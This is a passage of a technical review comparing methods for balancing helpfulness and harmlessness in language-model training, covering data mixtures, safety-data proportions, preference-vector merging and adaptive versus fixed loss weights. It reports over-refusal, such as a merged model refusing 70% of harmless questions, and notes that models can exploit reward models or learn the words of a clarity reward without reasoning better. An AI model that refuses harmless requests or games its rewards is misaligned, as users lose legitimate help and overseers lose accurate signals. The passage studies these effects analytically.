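| GPT-2 large | 69.1% | 72.1% | 64.7% |

The mixed models did worst in every row. In the SmolLM2 family, the shortfall shrank from about 6 points to 1 as the models grew, which fits what Bai and colleagues found. GPT-2 large doesn't fit the pattern, but its mixed models' results varied a lot between seeds.

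Separate tests show which abilities the mixed models lost. The next table reports how often the reward models scored the better response highest, averaged over all six base models.

| Test | Helpfulness only | Harmlessness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions (AlpacaEval, hard) | 95.6% | 15.9% | 94.2% |
| Refusing offensive requests | 18.7% | 99.0% | 87.0% |
| Refusing dangerous requests | 0.2% | 95.8% | 41.6% |
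| Questions a model should not answer | 11.2% | 88.7% | 31.2% |
| Polished answers to the wrong question (LLMBar) | 23.5% | 74.3% | 21.4% |

The mixed models kept almost all of the preference for helpful answers but lost more than half of the preference for refusing dangerous requests. The average over eight safety tests understates this loss. On that average, the mixed models trailed the harmlessness-only models by only about 10 points, because two of the tests give credit for answering harmless questions, which the harmlessness-only models almost never favored.

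Tanwar and Atanasova attribute the losses to interference between the objectives, but the proportions of data for each objective could also explain them. Their training set had 161,000 comparisons, the same number as in Anthropic's full collection. If the mixed models trained on all of it, about three quarters of their data concerned helpfulness, and we would expect the largest losses in refusals. Training at several proportions, as Bai and colleagues did, would help separate the two explanations.

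The researchers also conclude from the last row of the table that harmlessness training makes reward models harder to fool with superficially good answers. But the harmlessness-only models preferred the worse response in 84% of the ordinary pairs. They may just favor less impressive answers, which is the correct choice on a test where the wrong answer looks better.

Their analysis of neuron activations supports interference more directly. In each single-objective model, they selected the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation. The helpfulness and harmlessness sets overlapped by about 50%, compared with 30% for random sets. Switching off the shared neurons in the mixed models lowered accuracy by 10 points on the safety tests and 4.4 on the helpfulness tests, while switching off the neurons specific to one objective lowered it by about 1 point or less. The researchers then copied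 activations of the shared neurons into the mixed models, first from the helpfulness-only models and then from the harmlessness-only ones. The two changes usually moved accuracy in opposite directions on the safety tests, but there was almost no such pattern on the helpfulness tests.

### What more safety data does

In *Equilibrate RLHF*, Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) mixed different amounts of safety data with a fixed set of about 260,000 general examples and trained two models on the mixtures with DPO. Safety data made up 7% of the mixture with 20,000 safety examples and 19% with 60,000. The table gives the share of responses that GPT-4 judged safe on three sets of prompts, and the average score on 12 general benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, code and common sense. The last row for each model shows results for the researchers' own method.

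| Model | Safety examples | BeaverTails | WildChat | Company's own test | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | none | 95.4% | 80.6% | 53.8% | 67.3% |
| | 20,000 | 97.2% | 90.3% | 70.9% | 67.3% |
| | 60,000 | 99.3% | 95.2% | 77.6% | 59.8% |
| | 14,000, selected and masked | 98.2% | 93.5% | 90.2% | 67.9% |
| Qwen2-7B | none | 93.0% | 65.8% | 54.5% | 79.5% |
| | 20,000 | 95.3% | 84.7% | 69.9% | 79.3% |
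| | 60,000 | 98.2% | 90.5% | 76.6% | 71.0% |
| | 14,000, selected and masked | 97.1% | 92.0% | 90.8% | 80.4% |

In Tan and colleagues' table, both models became safer on every test as the safety data grew. Their general scores fell by about 8 points, but only when the data grew from 20,000 to 60,000 examples. Tan and colleagues argue that adding safety data makes models "over safe" rather than truly safe. The general benchmarks measure ability, however, so they don't directly show whether the models refused too many harmless requests.

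The researchers' first remedy was to choose the safety data by type. Some prompts contain explicit harmful content without bad intent, some have bad intent without explicit harmful content, and some have both. Adding more than about 3,000 examples of bad intent made little difference. Performance on explicit harmful content kept improving as they added data, probably because it depends on knowledge. For example, a model has to know that acetaminophen is a common painkiller and acetomorphine is heroin to respond safely to prompts about both. They settled on 10,000 examples of harmful content, 3,000 of bad intent and 1,000 of both.

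Their second remedy was to train only on the parts of a response that matter for safety. A reward model scores each token, and the algorithm compares the score $r_t$ with a baseline $b$, normally the average reward in the batch:

$$M_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the token is in the preferred response and } r_t > b, \\ 1 & \text{if the token is in the rejected response and } r_t \le b, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

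Multiplying the gradient by $M_t$ removes the influence of all other tokens. For instance, the model is no longer trained to avoid an inoffensive opening sentence in a dangerous answer. It is unclear how the mask works for DPO, because the paper's formula applies it to the loss for a whole pair, while the text describes a choice between tokens.

A further experiment with Qwen separates the effects of data selection and the mask. With the 14,000 selected examples and ordinary DPO, the model gave safe responses to 75% of the prompts in the company's test, about the same as with 60,000 unselected examples. Its general scores didn't fall. Adding the mask raised the share of safe responses to 90%.

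The mask's benefit is less certain on other prompts. On the two public test sets, ordinary DPO with 60,000 examples was slightly safer than the full method in three of four comparisons. The full method's large advantage appeared only on the company's own test, which the researchers have not released. They say it includes disputed political events and negative information about leaders, so part of the score measures whether a model avoids those subjects.

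### Learning the proportions

Developers can also let an algorithm choose the mixture. This is a bilevel optimization problem, in which the inner optimization trains the model on a given mixture and the outer one finds the mixture whose trained model does best on separate validation data. Solving it directly would require training a new model for every mixture considered.

Zhang, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Problems*, solve both problems together. Let $x$ be the proportions, $y$ the model's parameters, $g(x,y)$ the training loss and $f_s(x,y)$ the validation loss for objective $s$. They replace "the model has finished training" with the condition that the training gradient $\nabla_y g$ is zero, and they minimize the largest weighted validation loss:

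$$\min_{x,y}\ \max_s\ \lambda_s f_s(x,y) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \nabla_y g(x,y) = 0.$$

The algorithm turns the condition into a penalty on the squared length of $\nabla_y g$ and then updates the proportions and the model at the same time. The developer still chooses the weights $\lambda_s$, and the scale of the validation losses still matters, as it does for GroupDRO.

The researchers proved that the method converges if the training loss is convex in the model's parameters, which isn't the case for a language model. In the main experiments, they trained a reward model and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on HelpSteer, a dataset with ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. None of these objectives opposes helpfulness as strongly as harmlessness does.

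For the Llama model, the hypervolume was about 1,500 times that of the better of two earlier bilevel methods. With five objectives, hypervolume is a five-dimensional volume, so this gain would be a factor of only about 4 on each objective if spread evenly. The main comparisons are with other bilevel methods, so they don't show whether learned proportions beat a fixed mixture that a developer chose after a few trial runs.

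### Training separately and adding the differences

Mixing data fixes the balance before training starts, and methods that change the objectives' weights during training still produce a single model. If developers train a separate model for each objective and then merge the parameters, they can change the balance without retraining.

Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, start from one model after SFT and train four copies with DPO. One copy learns to prefer the more helpful response and another, with the labels swapped, the less helpful one. The other two do the same for harmlessness. The preference vector for an objective is the difference between the parameters of its two copies, $\phi = \theta_{+} - \theta_{-}$, and the merged model is

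$$\theta = \theta_{\text{base}} + \eta_{\text{help}}\, \phi_{\text{help}} + \eta_{\text{harm}}\, \phi_{\text{harm}},$$

where $\phi_{\text{harm}}$ is the vector for harmlessness. Changing the coefficients $\eta$ takes seconds.

Merging models is similar to adding their losses. If each objective's model takes one step of plain gradient descent from the same starting point, the parameter changes are $-\eta g_1$ and $-\eta g_2$, where $\eta$ is here the learning rate. Adding both changes to the starting point gives exactly the same model as one step on the summed loss. The results differ only over many steps, because each separate model moves away from the starting point without the other objective's gradient to correct it.

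Differences in scale therefore reappear as differences in vector length. The arithmetic is the same as for two conflicting gradients. If two vectors of length 10 and 1 are 120 degrees apart and have equal coefficients, the merged model moves 4 units backwards along the shorter one.

These lengths don't depend on the scale of the loss, however, because each model trains on one objective and Adam cancels any constant factor in its loss. They depend on the learning rate, the number of steps and how consistently the gradients point the same way. Noisy labels tend to shorten a vector, and a longer training run tends to lengthen it. Liang and colleagues used the same dataset and settings for both objectives, so their vectors were probably similar in length, and setting both coefficients to 1 was a reasonable default. A developer who merges vectors from unrelated projects should compare their lengths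 first.

Vector length also makes one of the paper's tests harder to interpret. Liang and colleagues compared full vectors with simpler ones that use only the positive copies, $\theta_{+} - \theta_{\text{base}}$. The full vectors did better on both objectives with all three models, and for Llama-3.1-8B the harmlessness score rose from 1.27 to 3.25. They attribute this to the additional information in the negative copies. But the changes in the positive and negative copies pointed in partly opposite directions, with cosines between −0.47 and −0.71. If those changes were equally long, the full vector was 1.7 to 1.85 times as long as the simpler one. A larger coefficient on the simpler vector might therefore have closed some of the gap.

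### The trade-offs of merging

The table compares methods on Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4o scored helpfulness and harmlessness, and the refusal rate is the share of harmless factual questions that the model refused to answer. Reward Soup also merges models, by averaging the parameters of two models, each trained with PPO on one reward. BFPO combines both objectives into a single ranking and trains on it once with DPO. "Safety first" is ordinary DPO that considers helpfulness only if both responses in a pair are safe.

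| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Refused harmless questions | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Soup | 5.81 | 8.60 | 18.9% | 31 hours |
| Safe RLHF | 5.94 | 8.44 | 21.2% | 19 hours |
| BFPO | 5.42 | 5.94 | 6.5% | 1 hour |
| DPO, safety first | 5.60 | 6.53 | 6.7% | 1 hour |
| Preference vectors | 6.09 | 8.04 | 10.1% | 4 hours |

Preference vectors gave the most helpful model but not the most harmless one, and results for two other base models were similar. In a small study with human judges, the preference-vector model's answers beat 78% of competing answers for helpfulness and 52% for harmlessness, while Reward Soup's beat 38% and 59%. The baselines didn't include DPO on a plain mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness labels, which would have shown more directly whether merging models is better than mixing data.

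The training algorithm makes a large difference. When Liang and colleagues built the vectors from PPO models instead, the harmlessness score from a reward model rose from 3.25 to 5.93, but the merged model refused 70% of the harmless questions. The PPO vectors were also hard to reproduce. Helpfulness vectors from different random seeds had an average cosine of 0.26, compared with 0.999 for DPO. The individual PPO copies were much more alike across seeds, with cosines of 0.87 to 0.93. The helpful and unhelpful copies therefore probably shared most of what was consistent across seeds, so subtracting one from the other left mainly the differences between runs.

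Adding more vectors brings the conflicts back. The table shows reward model scores for Llama-3.2-3B after the researchers added a vector for psychological support, one for honesty, or both.

| Vectors added to the base model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Psychological support | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | −2.27 | −4.57 | −1.58 |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | 1.39 | 3.59 | −1.92 | −1.17 |
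| The same, with psychological support | 1.04 | 2.91 | 6.49 | −1.86 |
| The same, with honesty | 2.27 | 3.37 | −2.60 | 0.35 |
| All four | 1.01 | 2.67 | 6.10 | −0.07 |

The merged model with all four vectors beats the base model on every measure, but it is less helpful and less harmless than the model with only the first two. The honesty vector on its own made the model more helpful, while the psychological support vector made it less honest. All the coefficients were presumably left at the default of 1. Psychological support improved the most and can lose some of that gain, so a developer could lower its coefficient and test the new balance without further training.

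## Whether adaptive balancing beats well-tuned fixed weights

Researchers often test a new balancing method against equal weights or a few preset fixed weights. A developer could instead train models with many different fixed weights and keep the best one. Three studies from 2022 and 2023 questioned whether adaptive methods outperform this approach in multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks at once. None of them involved training a language model to be helpful or harmless, but they set a standard for judging later alignment papers.

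### Translation with a full sweep of weights

Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, trained models to translate English into both French and Chinese. They expected two such different languages to interfere, and they kept the models small (120 million parameters) to make the interference worse. For the fixed weights, they varied the share of French examples from 10% to 90% in steps of 10 and tried six learning rates for each share, or 54 runs in total. They then tuned the learning rate for five alternatives, including MGDA, GradNorm and PCGrad, and gave every method the same batch size and number of steps.

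All the adaptive methods ended on the Pareto front that the fixed weights had traced. In most runs the adaptive weights barely moved during training, so the methods behaved like fixed weights that had not been deliberately chosen. Computing a separate gradient for each task also cut the training speed from about 12 steps per second to about 5. A model four times as deep, trained with fixed weights, ran at roughly the same speed as the adaptive methods and translated better into both languages.

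Fixed weights did significantly better than the adaptive methods when the researchers replaced Chinese with Romanian, for which they had only 610,000 examples, compared with 41 million for French. Fixed weights of about 30% and 70% gave the best results on new text in both languages, while the adaptive methods stayed close to equal weights.

The weights still matter. In a test on street photographs from the Cityscapes dataset, the loss for labelling objects was about ten times the loss for estimating depth, and most of the best trade-offs gave labelling less than 20% of the weight.

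Xin and colleagues also measured how much the choice of learning rates can skew a comparison. If a researcher tries only three learning rates, each ten times the last, the best result depends on where the grid starts. In the translation experiments, changing the starting point caused six to seven times as much variation as changing the random seed. Repeating a run with new seeds therefore can't show whether a method won only because the grid suited it. Published results for CelebA, the dataset of 40 facial attributes, suggest that this happens. MGDA's average error ranges from 8.25% to 10.82% across five papers, and the plain sum's from 8.71% to 9.99% across four or more.

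### A plain sum with ordinary regularization

In *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) gave every loss a weight of 1, without tuning, and added the regularization that developers already use for single tasks, such as dropout, a penalty on large parameters, and early stopping. On three image datasets, no adaptive method consistently beat this plain sum. They also used reinforcement learning to train simulated robots on sets of 10 and 50 tasks, and again found no significant advantage for adaptive methods. With 50 tasks, the plain sum took about 15 hours per run, while PCGrad and MGDA took more than a week.

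However, the robot baseline used normalized rewards, since the tasks' rewards differed in size. In an earlier study that favored PCGrad, the plain sum had scored much lower, which Kurin and colleagues attribute to a lack of reward normalization. Their result supports putting rewards on one scale and suggests that recombining the gradients adds little after that.

Their result on Cityscapes is harder to reconcile with the translation study. Equal weights did as well as any other method, despite the tenfold gap between the losses. But they chose the best point in training separately for each measure, so a model that was good at depth early on and at labelling later would have scored well on both. This could hide the trade-off that Xin and colleagues found.

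Kurin and colleagues suspect that adaptive methods help mainly by preventing overfitting. MGDA, for example, can stop while the summed loss could still fall a long way. On CelebA without other regularization, training on the plain sum of losses overfitted sooner than the adaptive methods did, but it reached about the same accuracy with early stopping.

A similar effect could mislead alignment researchers, because a method that changes the model less may appear to balance its objectives better. Researchers can guard against this by comparing models that have drifted equally far from the starting model, as Wang and colleagues did with the log-sigmoid transform.

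### Adam and the learning rate

In 2023, Elich and colleagues compared Adam with SGD with momentum. They combined each optimizer with equal weights and a range of balancing methods, tried ten learning rates, and trained two kinds of network on two image datasets. Of the 49 models on the four resulting Pareto fronts, 42 used Adam. Equal weights with Adam reached the front in three of the four settings, and no balancing method with SGD beat that combination on every measure in any setting.

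The optimizer also changed which method looked best. For one network on Cityscapes, uncertainty weighting ranked first with Adam and CAGrad ranked first with SGD.

The learning rate had a similar effect on a small two-parameter problem used in the CAGrad paper to show equal weights getting stuck. At the original learning rate of 0.001, equal weights with Adam failed to reach the optimum within 100,000 steps from at least one starting point, while CAGrad needed at most 57,700. At 0.01, equal weights needed 9,015 steps and CAGrad needed 11,239.

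Elich and colleagues' gradient measurements help explain why fixed weights do so well. The difference in gradient length between tasks stayed about the same throughout training, so a constant factor could correct much of it. AdaTask, which corrects the difference by keeping separate Adam running averages for each task, beat equal weights in almost every setting.

### Trade-offs that no fixed weight can reach

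One argument for adaptive methods is that some good models can't be reached with any fixed weights. On a plot of every possible model, with helpfulness on one axis and harmlessness on the other, choosing the model with the highest weighted sum is like sliding a ruler outwards, at a slope set by the weights, until it touches only the last model. If the Pareto front bulges outwards, the ruler can reach every model on it at some slope. If the front has a dent, the ruler rests on the rims and never touches the models inside.

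Suppose the only three models score (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10). The middle model is Pareto optimal. With a weight of $w$ on helpfulness, the weighted sums are

$$10w, \qquad 4, \qquad 10(1-w).$$

No value of $w$ makes the middle model win, because $w$ would have to be both below 0.4 and above 0.6. Multiplying the scores would select it, because its product is 16 and the others' products are 0.

Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, proved that fixed weights can miss parts of the Pareto front even in a very simple network. The tasks share the first of its two linear layers, and each has its own output in the second. Every task uses the same inputs and a squared-error loss, and the shared layer is too narrow to fit all the tasks at once. The proofs cover shared layers with either a single unit or one unit fewer than the number of tasks.

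For a single unit, fixed weights can reach the whole front if the signs of some tasks' best linear predictions can be flipped so that no two tasks' predictions are negatively correlated. Under some technical assumptions about the shape of the front, this condition is also necessary. Three tasks whose predictions are all negatively correlated with one another don't meet it, because flipping one leaves the other two negatively correlated. With random predictions, the chance of meeting the condition falls rapidly as the number of tasks grows.

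The researchers tested this on three tasks from a robotics dataset with 100,000 random sets of fixed weights. The resulting models tended to do well on only one or two tasks. MGDA found more balanced models in the middle of the Pareto front, which the fixed weights had largely missed.

The theorem is less worrying for helpfulness and harmlessness. With only two tasks, flipping one sign is always enough to pass the theorem's test, so fixed weights reach every trade-off in this kind of network. The theorem's tasks also have separate outputs and compete only for space in the shared layer, so a wide enough network can satisfy them all. But helpfulness and harmlessness are two judgements of the same response, so a larger model can't remove a genuine disagreement between them.

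Choosing between models at random can also fill in a dent in the front. Hu and colleagues show that if a system picks one of two networks at random for each input, its expected losses lie on the straight line between theirs. With this randomization, fixed weights can reach the whole front. A language model already samples its responses at random. If it could imitate the (10, 0) and (0, 10) models half the time each, it would average (5, 5) and beat the (4, 4) model on both objectives. The front of average rewards therefore has no dents for a model flexible enough to do this.

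Lu and colleagues cite dents in the Pareto front as a reason for changing reward weights during training. They argue that a language model's rewards are a highly non-convex function of its parameters. That makes training harder, but it doesn't show that the front has a dent, because the front depends only on which combinations of rewards are achievable.

Filling in a dent with random choices isn't always acceptable. A model that averages (5, 5) by giving harmful answers half the time is probably worse for users than one that always scores (4, 4). A developer who wants every response to be acceptable needs an objective that penalizes bad individual responses, such as a product of scores, and changing the weights of a sum doesn't add that penalty.

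Neither side has a full theoretical explanation. Xin and colleagues point to a proof that fixed weights can reach the entire Pareto front if all the losses are convex. Hu and colleagues accept the translation results but note that neural network losses are not convex, so the proof can't explain why fixed weights worked there.

### The cost of a sweep and rewards that change

Xin and colleagues admit that their own search for fixed weights took too much compute to be practical. With weights in steps of 10%, two objectives have 9 possible combinations, three have 36 and five have 126. At six learning rates each, a sweep for five objectives would take 756 training runs, too many to be feasible for a large model.

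Adaptive methods need tuning too. Xin and colleagues tried six values of GradNorm's $\alpha$ as well as different learning rates. An adaptive method also settles on one balance, which may not be the one the developer wants. If the method is slow, the developer could use the same time for a small sweep of fixed weights. In the robot experiment with 50 tasks, at least 11 runs of the plain sum could be done in the time of one PCGrad run.

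A better argument for adapting the weights is that rewards change as a language model learns. When Lu and colleagues trained on one reward at a time, responses reached their minimum length by about step 165, but clarity didn't peak until after step 240. As a reward nears its maximum, its influence in a weighted sum shrinks. The image and translation experiments provide little evidence about this, because the balance between tasks was fairly stable, and Xin and colleagues left reinforcement learning as an open question. But standardizing each reward already compensates for changes in its spread, with almost no extra computation.

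### Holding alignment papers to the same standard

The sceptics' work suggests asking whether the researchers behind a new method tried a range of fixed weights, tuned the learning rate for every method, repeated the training runs, and scored the models by something other than the rewards used in training. The table covers the first and last of these questions for methods from earlier sections.

| Method | Fixed weights in the comparison | How the researchers scored the models |
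|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | seven, of which two were in a useful range | GPT-4 |
| MO-GRPO | equal weights, and weights from frozen statistics | training rewards and GPT-4o-mini |
| GDPO | four weights on length, for one model | the same kinds of measure as in training, on new problems |
| Constrained GRPO | two sets, in the driving experiment | the same kinds of measure as in training, on new problems |
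| Dynamic reward weighting | three sets | training rewards, on new problems |
| GAPO | four, compared with the P-GAPO version | training rewards and GPT-4o |
| MGDA-Decoupled | equal weights | GPT-4o |
| RACO | the same weights that RACO received | separate grading models and GPT-5.1 |
| Preference vectors | no plain mixture of the two kinds of data | GPT-4o and people |

Reusing the training rewards is riskier for some objectives than for others. A model can't easily exploit a program that checks mathematical answers, but it can learn to write the words that earned Lu and colleagues' clarity reward without reasoning more clearly. Reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness are also easy to exploit, so an outside judge matters more for those two objectives.

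GDPO has one of the better results against a sweep of fixed weights. With a weight of 1 on the conditioned length reward, GDPO was more accurate on AIME than GRPO was at weights of 1, 0.5 or 0.25, and it kept to the length limit more often. Lowering the weight further would probably not have helped GRPO, since each reduction made its responses longer. The comparison used only one model and a test of 30 problems.

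Liu and colleagues repeated only their tool-calling experiments, which they ran five times. They took the training settings for these from an earlier GRPO recipe, which should favor GRPO if it favors either method. Because the learning rate matters so much, five runs at one setting are still weaker evidence than they seem.

The evidence for dynamic reward weighting is weaker still. Lu and colleagues list a single learning rate for their main GRPO experiments, and they repeated only the REINFORCE runs with a constant learning rate. With GRPO, the different training settings in their two experiments affected answer length about as much as changing the weights did.

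Liu and colleagues reported that GDPO improved on GRPO at both model sizes in their tool-calling setup, but independent results are mixed. When He and colleagues used GDPO as a baseline in the same setup, it beat GRPO with the smaller model but lost to it with the larger one. In the CorrGRPO coding experiments, GDPO and GRPO were almost tied at most model sizes.

GradNorm and MO-GRPO both found that well-chosen fixed weights did nearly as well as adaptive ones. Adaptive methods may therefore be useful mainly for finding good weights, which could take much less compute than a sweep.

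### Nine methods on the same language models

In 2026, Lu and Jiang compared nine methods directly on language models, including an equal-weight sum, Lagrange multipliers, dynamic reward weighting, PAMA, MGDA and GradNorm. They also tested their own method, COVER, which raises an objective's weight when the covariance between its reward and the training signal falls below a target. The main experiments rewarded answers to mathematics problems for being correct, short and clear.

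A run counted as suffering from interference if one objective fell well below its peak while another improved. This happened in 19 of 30 runs, and accuracy was always the objective that fell. Eighteen of those runs used one of two Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion parameters. With Qwen3-1.7B, only the equal-weight sum suffered from interference, and its accuracy fell 20 percentage points from its peak. Eight of the ten methods improved all three objectives on that model. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of method, but on Qwen3-1.7B most adaptive methods avoided a failure that equal weights caused.

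Reinforcement learning can be unstable even with one objective, so Lu and Jiang also trained the Qwen2.5 base model on accuracy alone. It finished at 53.5%, compared with 35.9% when they added the other two rewards with equal weights. Most of the drop in accuracy therefore came from combining the objectives.

Adaptive methods did not reliably prevent that loss. On the same base model, MGDA's accuracy fell 42 points from its peak, compared with 14 for the equal-weight sum and 4 for COVER. Lagrange multipliers and smooth Tchebycheff scalarization, which concentrates on whichever objective is furthest from its ideal value, both finished at 44% accuracy, slightly above COVER's 42%. But their answers were three to four times as long as COVER's, so the difference was mostly in how they balanced the objectives.

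COVER's gains are measured against equal weights, so they don't rule out the sceptics' objection that a well-tuned fixed weight might do as well. In a test with three random seeds, its strongest setting raised final accuracy from 35.8% to 43.5% but lowered the brevity score from 0.959 to 0.859. The covariance for accuracy never reached its target, so the algorithm raised the weight on accuracy at every step, until that weight made up 74% of the total. A fixed accuracy weight somewhere between the baseline's one third and 74% might have worked as well.

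COVER made little difference on some other tasks. When Lu and Jiang trained a model to follow instructions, COVER finished within 0.03 of the equal-weight sum on every objective, while most of the other methods and uneven fixed weights improved one objective at the expense of another. In a summarization experiment, training with equal weights shortened the summaries from 44 tokens to about 4, and COVER didn't prevent this.

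Lu is also the lead author of the paper on dynamic reward weighting, so the study is an independent test of the older methods but not of that method or COVER. The researchers had to adapt some of the older methods to language models. PAMA failed to learn in both of Lu's studies, which could reflect a problem with the method or with these versions of it. Many of the comparisons, including the 30 runs, used only one random seed per method and model.

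Interference did not disappear in larger models. With dynamic reward weighting, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 67% to 51%, while Qwen3-8B improved on all three objectives, as the smaller Qwen3 model had. Leading commercial models are probably much larger than these. Careful balancing may matter less at that scale, since Bai and colleagues found that larger reward models were less sensitive to the data mixture. However, their reinforcement learning still over-optimized harmlessness.
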